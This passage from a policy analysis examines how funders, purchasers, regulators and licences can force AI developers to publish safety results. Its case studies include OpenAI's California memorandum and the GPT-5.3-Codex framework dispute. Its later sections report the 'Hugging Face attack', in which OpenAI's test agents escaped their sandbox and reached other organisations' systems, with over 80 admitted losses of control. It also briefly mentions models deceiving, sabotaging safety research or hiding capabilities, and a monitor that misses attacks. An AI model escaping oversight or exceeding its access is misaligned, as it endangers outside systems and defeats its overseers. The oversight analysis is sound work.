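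DSIT, the British government department responsible for AISI, has a more detailed template for its grants under the Alignment Project. The template lets recipients charge the cost of publishing their results to the grant but doesn't require them to publish. It does require DSIT's logo on any publicity material for the funded work. A grant manager could still make publication a milestone, because the template leaves the milestones blank.

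DSIT could already enforce such a milestone, because it pays in instalments after the recipient has done the work and paid for it. (AISI's Challenge Fund also pays monthly in arrears, once it has a milestone report, according to AISI's *Grants*.) The template's payment table has six monthly rows. If the instalments were equal and the last one depended on a published report, DSIT would be withholding about 17% of the grant until publication. The recipient has to claim each instalment by the tenth working day of the following month, which is too soon for most journals to publish a report, so the milestone should require one on a public website.

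For a serious breach, DSIT can suspend payments, reduce the grant or demand some or all of the money back. If the problem can be fixed, the recipient gets a chance to fix it first. But the agreement lasts only for the funding period, so it would have to say that a duty to publish six months later still applies. The template's definition of confidential information could also be an obstacle because it includes information the parties develop during the project. The recipient owns what it produces, but a cautious university lawyer might still ask DSIT for permission to publish work that AISI staff had helped with. The publication clause should say that no permission is needed.

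The template also gives DSIT an irrevocable licence to use and publish everything the recipient produces, which continues after the funding ends. If a recipient hands over a full report but refuses to publish it, DSIT may be able to publish it. However, the licence is for "supporting other projects", a limit that a drafter should remove. It also doesn't oblige DSIT to publish anything, so it offers no protection if the result embarrasses the department.

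### A 10% holdback

Alder, an invented research company, has a £200,000 grant to test the system that monitors Larch's models. The funder will hold back 10%, or £20,000, until the results are public. Alder finds that the monitor misses most attacks.

Writing up the results would cost Alder £8,000. Larch is also a client, and its other work brings Alder £60,000 in profit. Alder thinks it has an even chance of losing that work if it publishes, which adds an expected cost of £30,000 and brings the total to £38,000.

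By the same reasoning as for a fine, Alder publishes when

*q* × (*H* + *E*) > *C*

where *H* is the holdback, *E* the value of staying eligible for other grants, *C* the cost of publishing, and *q* the chance that the funder will actually carry out its threat. Suppose another grant would bring Alder £40,000 in profit and it has an even chance of winning one, so that *E* is £20,000.

| Unwelcome result | Cost of publishing | Holdback alone | Holdback and ineligibility |
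|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's method didn't work, but nobody else minds | £8,000 | Enough if *q* is above 40% | Enough if *q* is above 20% |
| Larch's monitor fails, and Larch is a client | £38,000 | Never enough | Enough if *q* is above 95% |
| Larch took the grant itself and would lose £5 million in profit | £5 million | Never enough | Never enough |

A 10% holdback works well against the most common excuses, such as a lack of time to write up a dull result. It is much less effective when the result would upset someone who pays the researcher. A holdback alone would have to exceed 19% of the grant to get Alder to publish the finding about Larch, even if Alder were certain to lose the money by not publishing.

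A larger holdback would also be harder on small groups. Alder has already paid its staff, so it has to borrow or use savings until the final payment arrives. AISI changed one of its grant programmes to ease cash-flow problems, particularly for smaller organisations. This suggests that late payment can keep some small groups from taking part.

Making publishing cheaper is often better. The funder can pay for the £8,000 write-up, as DSIT's template allows, and can refuse to fund tests of Larch's models by a company that works for Larch. If it did both, publishing the finding would cost the recipient almost nothing, so a 10% holdback would be more than enough.

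### Model cards as a condition of federal contracts

Governments have more influence over developers when they buy models than when they fund research, because developers want the sale. The White House budget office (OMB) sets rules for these purchases in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", which says models the government buys should be truthful and ideologically neutral.

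Since 11 December 2025, agencies seeking to buy a large language model have had to ask the seller for its acceptable use policy, "Model, System, and/or Data Cards", user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. Another optional question asks what the seller changed to comply with any government other than the federal one, which could include California. (The federal government has also used its funding as leverage against state AI laws.)

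OMB tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then end the contract if the seller breaks one of them and refuses to correct the problem. Losing a large contract could cost a developer far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

But the memorandum only requires the seller to give these documents to the agency. It doesn't require anyone to publish them. It also doesn't specify what a card must contain, so a seller could supply one that covers political bias in detail and leaves out every biology test. Developers that already publish a system card can submit the same file, so the rule gives the public nothing new from them.

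Enforcement is harder when agencies buy models through resellers, as they often do. OMB acknowledges that the information available then depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. If the developer refuses, the agency can withhold payment from the reseller, but the reseller doesn't have the test results. The reseller therefore needs the same condition in its own contract with the developer.

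Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending the contract. This timing is sensible because a seller in the middle of a contract has little reason to accept new terms but may want the extension. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB renews it, and it doesn't apply to national security systems.

Agencies could turn this into a publication precondition by adding one sentence to each contract. It would require the developer to post the card publicly before the agency paid its first invoice, and to update the card before the agency switched on a changed model. OMB already tells agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures when a seller adds new features.

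### Access to public computing

A provider of computing power can attach similar conditions. It supplies computing time gradually and can stop at any point, but it can't take back hours a researcher has already used, so its main sanction is to refuse further access.

The Kempner Institute (2024), an AI research institute at Harvard, says that work done on its computing cluster, including code and data, should be openly available for non-commercial academic use by the date of publication, whether in a journal, on a preprint server or on a blog. Researchers who can't release all their data need approval before they use the cluster, so they have to justify withholding data before they know whether the results are embarrassing.

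A group that never publishes its work can't miss the deadline. But faculty members must also file a yearly report that lists the projects they ran and links to any publications. An administrator could compare the projects with the publications and ask about those that used a lot of computing time but led to no publications.

California has not yet settled the terms for CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed in SB 53. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, creates a consortium to design the cluster and recommend "parameters for use", including how to choose users and projects. The statute doesn't mention publication, and the whole section takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. The official register entry, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists no filing.

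The consortium could recommend that users publish their results within 12 months of their last job on the cluster. That date would come from the cluster's logs, so users couldn't avoid the deadline by calling a finished project "ongoing". Any group that missed the deadline would lose access until it published. Because the consortium dissolves when it submits its report, it should also say who will check that users publish.

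Such a rule would mostly affect universities and small companies. Larch, with its own data centres, would have no reason to apply.

### Companies that don't need the money

Research grants are too small to persuade a leading developer to publish a damaging result. The Alignment Project awarded just over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the project's funders, so leading developers are helping to pay for these grants.

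A funder can still get information about a rich company's models published by paying someone else to test them. The tester may need the company's permission to use an unreleased model, and the company may ask for a veto over publication in return, as Anthropic did with two of METR's reviews. The funder should read the access agreement before awarding the grant, and refuse to pay for tests whose results the company can suppress.

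The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, has managed the AI Safety Fund directly since 2025. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund supports independent research and enables outside evaluations of frontier models. Researchers who use this funding to evaluate forum members' models also need a written right to publish without the funder's approval.

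Contracts can affect developers directly if enough customers act together. Suppose publishing a failed safety test would cost Larch £20 million in profit, while each hospital network that buys its model brings in £500,000. Larch would rather lose one network than publish. If more than 40 networks refused to buy without the results, publishing would be cheaper. But Larch could break up the group by offering some of them a discount and a private copy of the card. Federal purchasing rules are more promising than separate hospital contracts because a central buyer is harder to divide.

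Even a government may waive the publication condition if it badly wants the model. An agency that defends networks, for example, could reasonably decide that it needs the best cybersecurity model more than it needs a public card. The companies with the worst results also have the most reason to refuse the condition, so it may fail where it would be most useful. A purchasing rule could allow exceptions but require the agency to publish each one, with the company's name and its reason for refusing. Other customers would then know which results to ask about before signing.

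## Attaching publication conditions to licences and approvals

A customer's publication condition covers only that customer's purchases, whereas a government that decides who may sell a product can apply the same condition to a whole market. People often call this permission a licence, but the word also means a copyright holder's consent for others to use its work. A publication condition can go into either kind:

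| | Official permission | Copyright licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A public authority | The developer that owns the model |
| Who has to disclose | The developer | Whoever uses or modifies the model |
| Who can invoke the condition | The authority | The developer, and usually nobody else |
| What a breach can cost | The right to sell or operate | The right to use the model |

Only a condition on official permission can force a developer to publish its own safety results. An authority could stop Larch, the invented company, from selling a model until it publishes the model's biology results. A copyright licence can't force Larch to publish, because Larch writes the licence.

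### Permission to sell a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can first demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model. It may then negotiate binding commitments with the developer. Otherwise, it can ask the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is formally a "request", the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. Companies that build on the model can complain to the Commission, and the Act's scientific panel can warn it of a risk, but neither can restrict the model.

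The Commission doesn't approve general-purpose models in advance. A developer can start selling before any official has read its safety report, so the EU can only restrict market access later. The Act allows this only where it is necessary and appropriate, and taking a model off the market over one late summary would probably fail that test. The Commission would more likely ask for the summary first. A recall works much better for a model that runs on the developer's servers than for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

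A company may also decide to forgo the market. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withheld rights to the image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable. A strict access condition could likewise leave Europeans without the model or the safety document.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. As introduced, it sets no score that a model must reach. The evidence would go to the government, and developers would not have to publish it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

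The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation. Birch, a hypothetical developer that gains $2 million a day by launching early, might still launch if it expected the minimum fine. The requirement works as a precondition only if someone can stop the sale, such as a court that can order Birch to switch the model off.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which the company argued that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Such a requirement could cover models before release, which a condition on sale would not. But the proposal, as reported, doesn't specify who would check the safeguards or who could stop a company that failed to show them.

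### Data before sale, or afterwards

Regulators of other dangerous products have tried requiring data either before or after sale. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires data before sale. Under a rule titled "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). By May 2018, the last of the original deadlines, companies had registered about 21,500 substances.

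The contents of the dossiers were often poor. ECHA checks at registration that a dossier is complete, but the law excludes data quality from that check. ECHA later examines some dossiers more closely, and in 2018 it found that roughly three-quarters of the 286 it checked lacked important safety information. It had chosen many of them because it suspected gaps, so the share across all dossiers was probably lower. The companies were already selling the chemicals by the time of these closer checks. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission was still proposing to revoke the registrations of companies whose dossiers didn't comply.

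Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. After approval, the company normally has to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients really do better.

The inspector general of the US health department reported in September 2022 that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 (about 13% of all the approvals) had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. This count leaves out trials that finished late. The chemicals and drug figures measure different failures, so they can't show which system works better. They do suggest that companies required to file before selling will file something, so the authority has to check its quality. It also has to watch for delays when companies may file afterwards,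 because they have less reason to hurry.

The drug Makena shows how long it can take to withdraw an approval. The FDA approved it in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth, and in 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the FDA did not withdraw the approval until April 2023.

An authority that wants more evidence has more leverage before approval, when it can wait and the delay costs the applicant money, than after approval, when the company earns money while the authority builds its case. Patients and doctors may believe that the product works and object to losing it, and officials may hesitate to admit that their first decision was wrong. Congress addressed part of this problem in December 2022 by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval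 and giving the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

Delays in withdrawal would be a bigger problem for AI models. Makena's withdrawal took two and a half years from the proposal, and most customers would have replaced an AI model by then. A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, so the delay would come from the legal process and from customers who had built the model into their work.

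An authority can avoid much of this by letting the permission expire. Europe already does so with conditional approvals of medicines, which last one year and need renewal. A clause for an AI model might read:

> This approval ends 120 days after launch unless the authority has confirmed that the developer has published the full results of the follow-up test. If the approval ends, the developer may not accept new customers. Existing customers have another 60 days to move to another model.

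Larch would then have to publish to keep selling, and the authority wouldn't have to open a case to withdraw the approval. The extra 60 days protect a hospital that has done nothing wrong. The clause should also extend the approval automatically if Larch publishes on time but the authority is slow to check. Otherwise, an understaffed office could accidentally remove good products from the market.

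### The memorandum between OpenAI and California

In October 2025, OpenAI obtained something close to an official approval with conditions. Its nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI wanted to turn into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, this mattered because investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure in which they could own shares.

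California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have opposed OpenAI's recapitalization plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he described a year and a half of investigation and said the concessions he had secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized". His *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October, sets out the terms on which he agreed not to object.

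On safety and security issues, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on its board. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

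The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes: a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the nonprofit's special share rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that lacks required information doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21 days. The nonprofit also pays the reasonable cost of any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. But the memorandum doesn't state that OpenAI must wait for his approval, so if he objects, he may have to go to court before the 21 days run out.

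The nonprofit must also tell him in advance about material changes to the safety committee's authority, but the clause sets no fixed notice period. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to notify him when a model escapes from a test.

OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. It must also give the attorney general the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval right.

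The public gets much less. The company must publish its charter, a statement of principles and, at least once a year, a report that demonstrates "progress toward its mission". The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must cover. If the report described medical research and charitable grants in detail but left out every safety test, OpenAI could fairly argue that it had complied. Public benefit corporations already issue reports on the good they do, and The Conversation notes that their boards decide what to report.

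**Remedies.** The memorandum sets no fines and doesn't provide for unwinding the restructuring if OpenAI breaks a term. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general could ask the court to order OpenAI to comply, but an order to publish a late report would do little more than embarrass OpenAI. Outsiders such as customers or charities have no stated right to enforce the terms.

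His strongest argument may come from the conditions on his promise not to object. The promise depends on OpenAI having omitted no material facts from what it gave him, and he reserved all his rights. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI had asked him to investigate whether OpenAI withheld details of a contract with Cerebras, a chip company. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum, so it couldn't have withheld the signed deal. It could have withheld advanced negotiations, but nobody has established that it did.

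Even if the attorney general proved such an omission, he would face the same difficulty as the FDA. SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment in the restructured company two months after the agreement, and a judge would be reluctant to undo a structure that investors and employees now depend on. The attorney general had most of his bargaining power before 28 October 2025, when OpenAI announced that the restructuring was complete.

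The memorandum has no expiry date and can end only if both sides agree in writing. These terms make it much stronger than a grant agreement that expires with the funding, and stronger than a company policy that OpenAI could revise alone. A few terms last only as long as the nonprofit holds its special shares, but giving up those shares would probably require notice.

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set similar conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI must give the state's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. This covers more than the four changes California lists, but OpenAI could dispute which changes are "significant".

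### What OpenAI had done after a year

| Term | Deadline | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board | Late October 2026 | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September |
| A safety committee that can stop a release | Continuous | Kolter testified about two formal requests to delay models |
| A public report on progress towards the mission | At least yearly | No report that OpenAI identifies as this one appears to be public |
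| The safety committee's contract, given to the attorney general | "Promptly" | Unknown |
| Meetings with the attorney general's office | Quarterly, or twice a year for the nonprofit | Unknown |

The clearest success is the term requiring a new director, which had a number, a deadline and a result that anyone could check. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners who had asked Bonta for stronger oversight, concedes that OpenAI met this term about six weeks early. It criticises the company for doing the bare minimum at the last minute, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That is a reasonable complaint about the term Bonta negotiated, but OpenAI did what it required.

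The *Report Card* is an advocacy source, and some of its other criticisms go beyond the memorandum's text. It claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. The clause obliges the company to provide the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and lets the nonprofit's board decide what those are if the two disagree, but it doesn't mention the committee or set a staffing level. The *Report Card* also criticises OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement. The Conversation found that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission on a tax form, but the memorandum protects the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the change on the form wasn't in itself a breach.

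The evidence on the safety committee is more encouraging, though thin. Not For Private Gain (2026), another group critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that, besides the two formal requests, the committee's questions had delayed models many times, and he reported no pushback. He didn't name the models in the quoted passage, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or asked for a few more days of routine testing.

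The group also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors had staff of their own. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the committee heard about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack. When the deal was signed, Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence (KPBS, 2025).

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* gives a more favourable account, stating that the company made several changes after talks with the two attorneys general and that these changes had improved it. OpenAI described the result as the industry's strongest form of "mission-focused governance". The nonprofit has also been more active as a charity, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that it planned to give away $1 billion within a year. The pledge is good evidence of charitable work, but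 the memorandum sets no amount for grants, and the pledge doesn't show how the safety committee performed.

Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. The conditions have changed who sits on the board and given the safety committee firmer authority. They have done less to inform the public, or perhaps even the attorney general. He had to subpoena information after the Hugging Face attack. When he sued OpenAI in November 2026, the grounds reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) were public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, not a breach of the memorandum.

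Outsiders can only ask him to enforce the memorandum. In May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI urged him to examine whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments before it sold shares to the public. The timing was sensible, because a share sale is another benefit that OpenAI wants. But an ordinary sale that left control with the nonprofit might not even trigger the 21-day notice. A better memorandum would have used the sale to enforce the reporting term:

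> By 31 October each year, the company will publish a list of every model that the Safety and Security Committee delayed or stopped, with the date and the reason. The company will not offer shares to the public while a report is overdue.

Some reasons might need redaction, for which the company could use the same log and independent reader as for a system card.

### Copyright licences for models

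A developer that releases a model's weights can attach conditions to their use. Some of these conditions require disclosure:

- **Llama:** Meta's acceptable use policy forbids users from failing to tell people about the known dangers of their AI systems.
- **BLOOM:** The responsible-use licence for this 2022 language model forbids spreading its text without making clear that a machine wrote it.
- **Kimi K2:** The Chinese company Moonshot AI requires very large commercial users to display the model's name in their products.

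The Llama term comes closest to requiring a safety disclosure, but it doesn't specify a document, a deadline or any tests, so a company could comply with one vague warning at the bottom of a web page. Responsible-use licences generally also require anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same restrictions on recipients. This matters because most people who use a modified model never deal with the original developer.

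A user who breaks Meta's terms can lose the right to use Llama and have to delete it. But Meta first has to discover the breach, which is difficult when a company runs a modified copy on its own servers. Meta also has little reason to look, because a developer that gives away its weights wants people to use them and suffers no direct loss when a small company fails to warn its customers. The customers who are harmed usually aren't parties to the licence and can't invoke it.

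No court appears to have enforced a safety-disclosure term in an AI model's licence. The nearest precedent is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which a US appeals court considered an open-source licence for model-railway software. The licence let people distribute modified copies "provided that" they met terms such as describing their changes. The court held that these terms were conditions of the licence, so someone who ignored them could be liable for copyright infringement, and the owner could seek an order to stop distribution. If the terms had been mere promises, the owner might have had only a contract claim, with little money to recover for a missing notice.

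The case doesn't settle the question for AI models. Unlike software, which people write, model weights are set by an automated training process, so a court might decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. Without copyright, a licence would still bind someone who had accepted it as a contract, but perhaps not someone who got the weights from a third party.

A developer that wants to try can at least use the stronger wording. Larch might write:

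> You may distribute a modified version of this model provided that you first publish its results on the tests in Schedule A, including the settings and number of attempts, on the page where you offer the download.

Larch, or a volunteer, could check that page in a few minutes. The clause can't apply to copies that Larch has already released under an irrevocable licence, and it doesn't affect people who keep their modified models private. It would be easier to enforce if the website hosting the models helped. Hugging Face could refuse to list a modified version until its page contains the results, and it wouldn't need to own any copyright to do so.

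## Enforcing a requirement after a suspected breach

Hugging Face could delist a model without proving anything in court. An authority that wants to punish a developer has to learn about the breach, obtain evidence that the developer holds and usually persuade a judge. A case can fail at any of these stages:

| Stage | What has to happen | Why cases stall |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | Someone who knows about the breach reports it | The people who know fear for their jobs |
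| Complaint | An authority decides to investigate | The broken promise has two possible readings, or the office is busy |
| Demand for information | The developer hands over its records | It sends very little |
| Suit | The authority proves its case | Litigation takes years |
| Remedy | A court orders something that changes the developer's behaviour | The fine is small, or the model is already obsolete |

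The chance *p* that a breach leads to a penalty is the product of the chances of success at each stage. If each of the five stages has a 70% chance of success, *p* is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If insiders report only 10% of breaches and each later stage succeeds 90% of the time, *p* is about 6.6%. Doubling the reporting rate would then raise *p* to 13%, while winning every suit would raise it only to 7.3%. An authority should therefore work first on the stage where most cases fail.

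### Tips from staff

The public can see that a system card is missing, but often only employees know that the company left out a failed test. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer can't use a contract to forbid such reports. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

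SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and critics object that this leaves out most of the people who might see something wrong. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 11 months on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors. SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who reported the fault.

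Many employees fall outside the rule too. Suppose an engineer who maintains servers at Larch, the invented company, sees test models reaching the internet. She isn't responsible for assessing risk, so SB 53 doesn't protect her. California's general labour law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of law. That would help her if Larch had committed in its framework to keeping its tests offline, because breaking the framework breaks SB 53. But if the framework doesn't cover this, the danger she wants to report may not be a violation.

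A legislature could safely protect everyone who works on a developer's models, whatever their contract, when they report to the attorney general. Covering only safety staff has some justification, since they are the most likely to know about a breach and companies worry that people who only half understand a project will leak its secrets. But SB 53 protects only reports to authorities and to people inside the company, so covering more workers wouldn't give anyone a right to send documents to a newspaper.

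From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports with names removed. A low number of reports could mean that developers are behaving well or that few employees dare to use the law, so the summary should also include the number of reports from people whom the law doesn't protect.

### The Midas Project's allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can also start a case by comparing a developer's documents with each other. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the allegation as a possible first test of SB 53, which had then been in force for less than six weeks.

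Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "High" category for cybersecurity. Nolan writes that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

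OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. In the safety report it published with the model, it said they were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify the meaning.

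The dispute therefore depends on two questions, what the framework requires and what the model can do. If the safeguards were missing, the possible outcomes are:

| Reading of the framework | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk alone requires the safeguards (Midas Project) | Breach | Breach |
| Both conditions must be present (OpenAI) | No breach | Breach |

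OpenAI has to be right on both questions, while the Midas Project needs only one of them.

OpenAI weakened its position by admitting that the wording was ambiguous and clarifying it only when it released the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. This complaint is fair even if OpenAI had always intended the narrower reading, because a safety rule is of little use to outsiders if they learn what it means only after it should have been applied.

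The evidence on autonomy is less clear. OpenAI relied on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on expert judgement, including its internal Safety Advisory Group's. It conceded that it could not definitively measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That makes OpenAI's conclusion doubtful but doesn't refute it, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever the framework means by long-range autonomy.

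OpenAI could argue that its reading of the framework was reasonable and held in good faith. SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading claims, but the exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons for this policy, since announcing every inquiry would damage companies that had done nothing wrong. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the office examined the allegation, rejected it or never looked at it. The office doesn't appear to have announced any finding since. Six months after the release, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told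 a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 asks so little: a company chooses its own plan, changes it when necessary and doesn't violate it or lie about it. The ease of changing the plan is also why a dispute like this shouldn't drag on. Contract law often resolves ambiguity against whoever wrote the words, and a disclosure statute could do the same:

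> If a framework has two reasonable readings, the developer must follow the more protective one until it publishes a clarification.

Under this clause, OpenAI could still have adopted its narrower reading, but it would have had to publish that reading before the release. The clause might encourage developers to promise less, so it would work best alongside a minimum level of precision. An attorney general could also give complainants a date by which the office will tell them whether it has closed their case, without publicly naming the company.

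### The investigation of OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack was much harder to ignore, and several authorities asked OpenAI for information about it. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress also asked for records, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. Public demands like these can embarrass a company, but the company can decline to answer unless whoever is asking has the legal power to compel it.

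Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had such a power. He opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for records. His department was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

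How an authority asks for information partly determines what it learns. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list what outsiders still needed to know shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role, including how difficult the sandbox was to escape, which prompts and incentives the agents had, and how the test models' safeguards differed from those of public models. Outsiders also needed to know when OpenAI detected the breach, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, and how it would make further tests safe.

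A subpoena should turn each question into a request for a particular record. "All information about the incident" leaves the company to decide what is relevant, but a request for every security alert from 1 May to 21 July, with the time at which a person first read it, leaves much less room. A table of incidents with fixed columns would be useful too, because a blank cell shows what is missing:

| Incident | Model's first unauthorised action | First alert | Date a person investigated | Systems reached | Owner notified |
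|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | |

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, summarised this as an accusation that OpenAI had obstructed the investigation.

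OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He also said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, which included publishing technical and independent reports. Neither the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him addressing the claim that OpenAI withheld details of other incidents. The company's account and the attorney general's could both be partly true, since a company can publish a lot about one attack while telling a regulator little about others.

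OpenAI might have had defensible reasons for some of the redactions. The messages could identify victims or describe flaws that their owners hadn't yet fixed, and any record a company under investigation hands over could become evidence against it. These are reasons to negotiate confidentiality, but they don't justify withholding a simple count with dates. A judge can decide whether particular redactions went too far.

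Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a definition of lost control, nobody can tell how many involved another organisation's systems and how many were only an agent opening the wrong file. SB 53's incident reports probably wouldn't have revealed the number, because the law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury.

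### The suit of 16 November 2026

Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its public benefit corporation on 16 November, about seven weeks after serving the subpoena and 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The suit makes two claims.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and it failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also objects to the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems.

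A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected device, and that this danger outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

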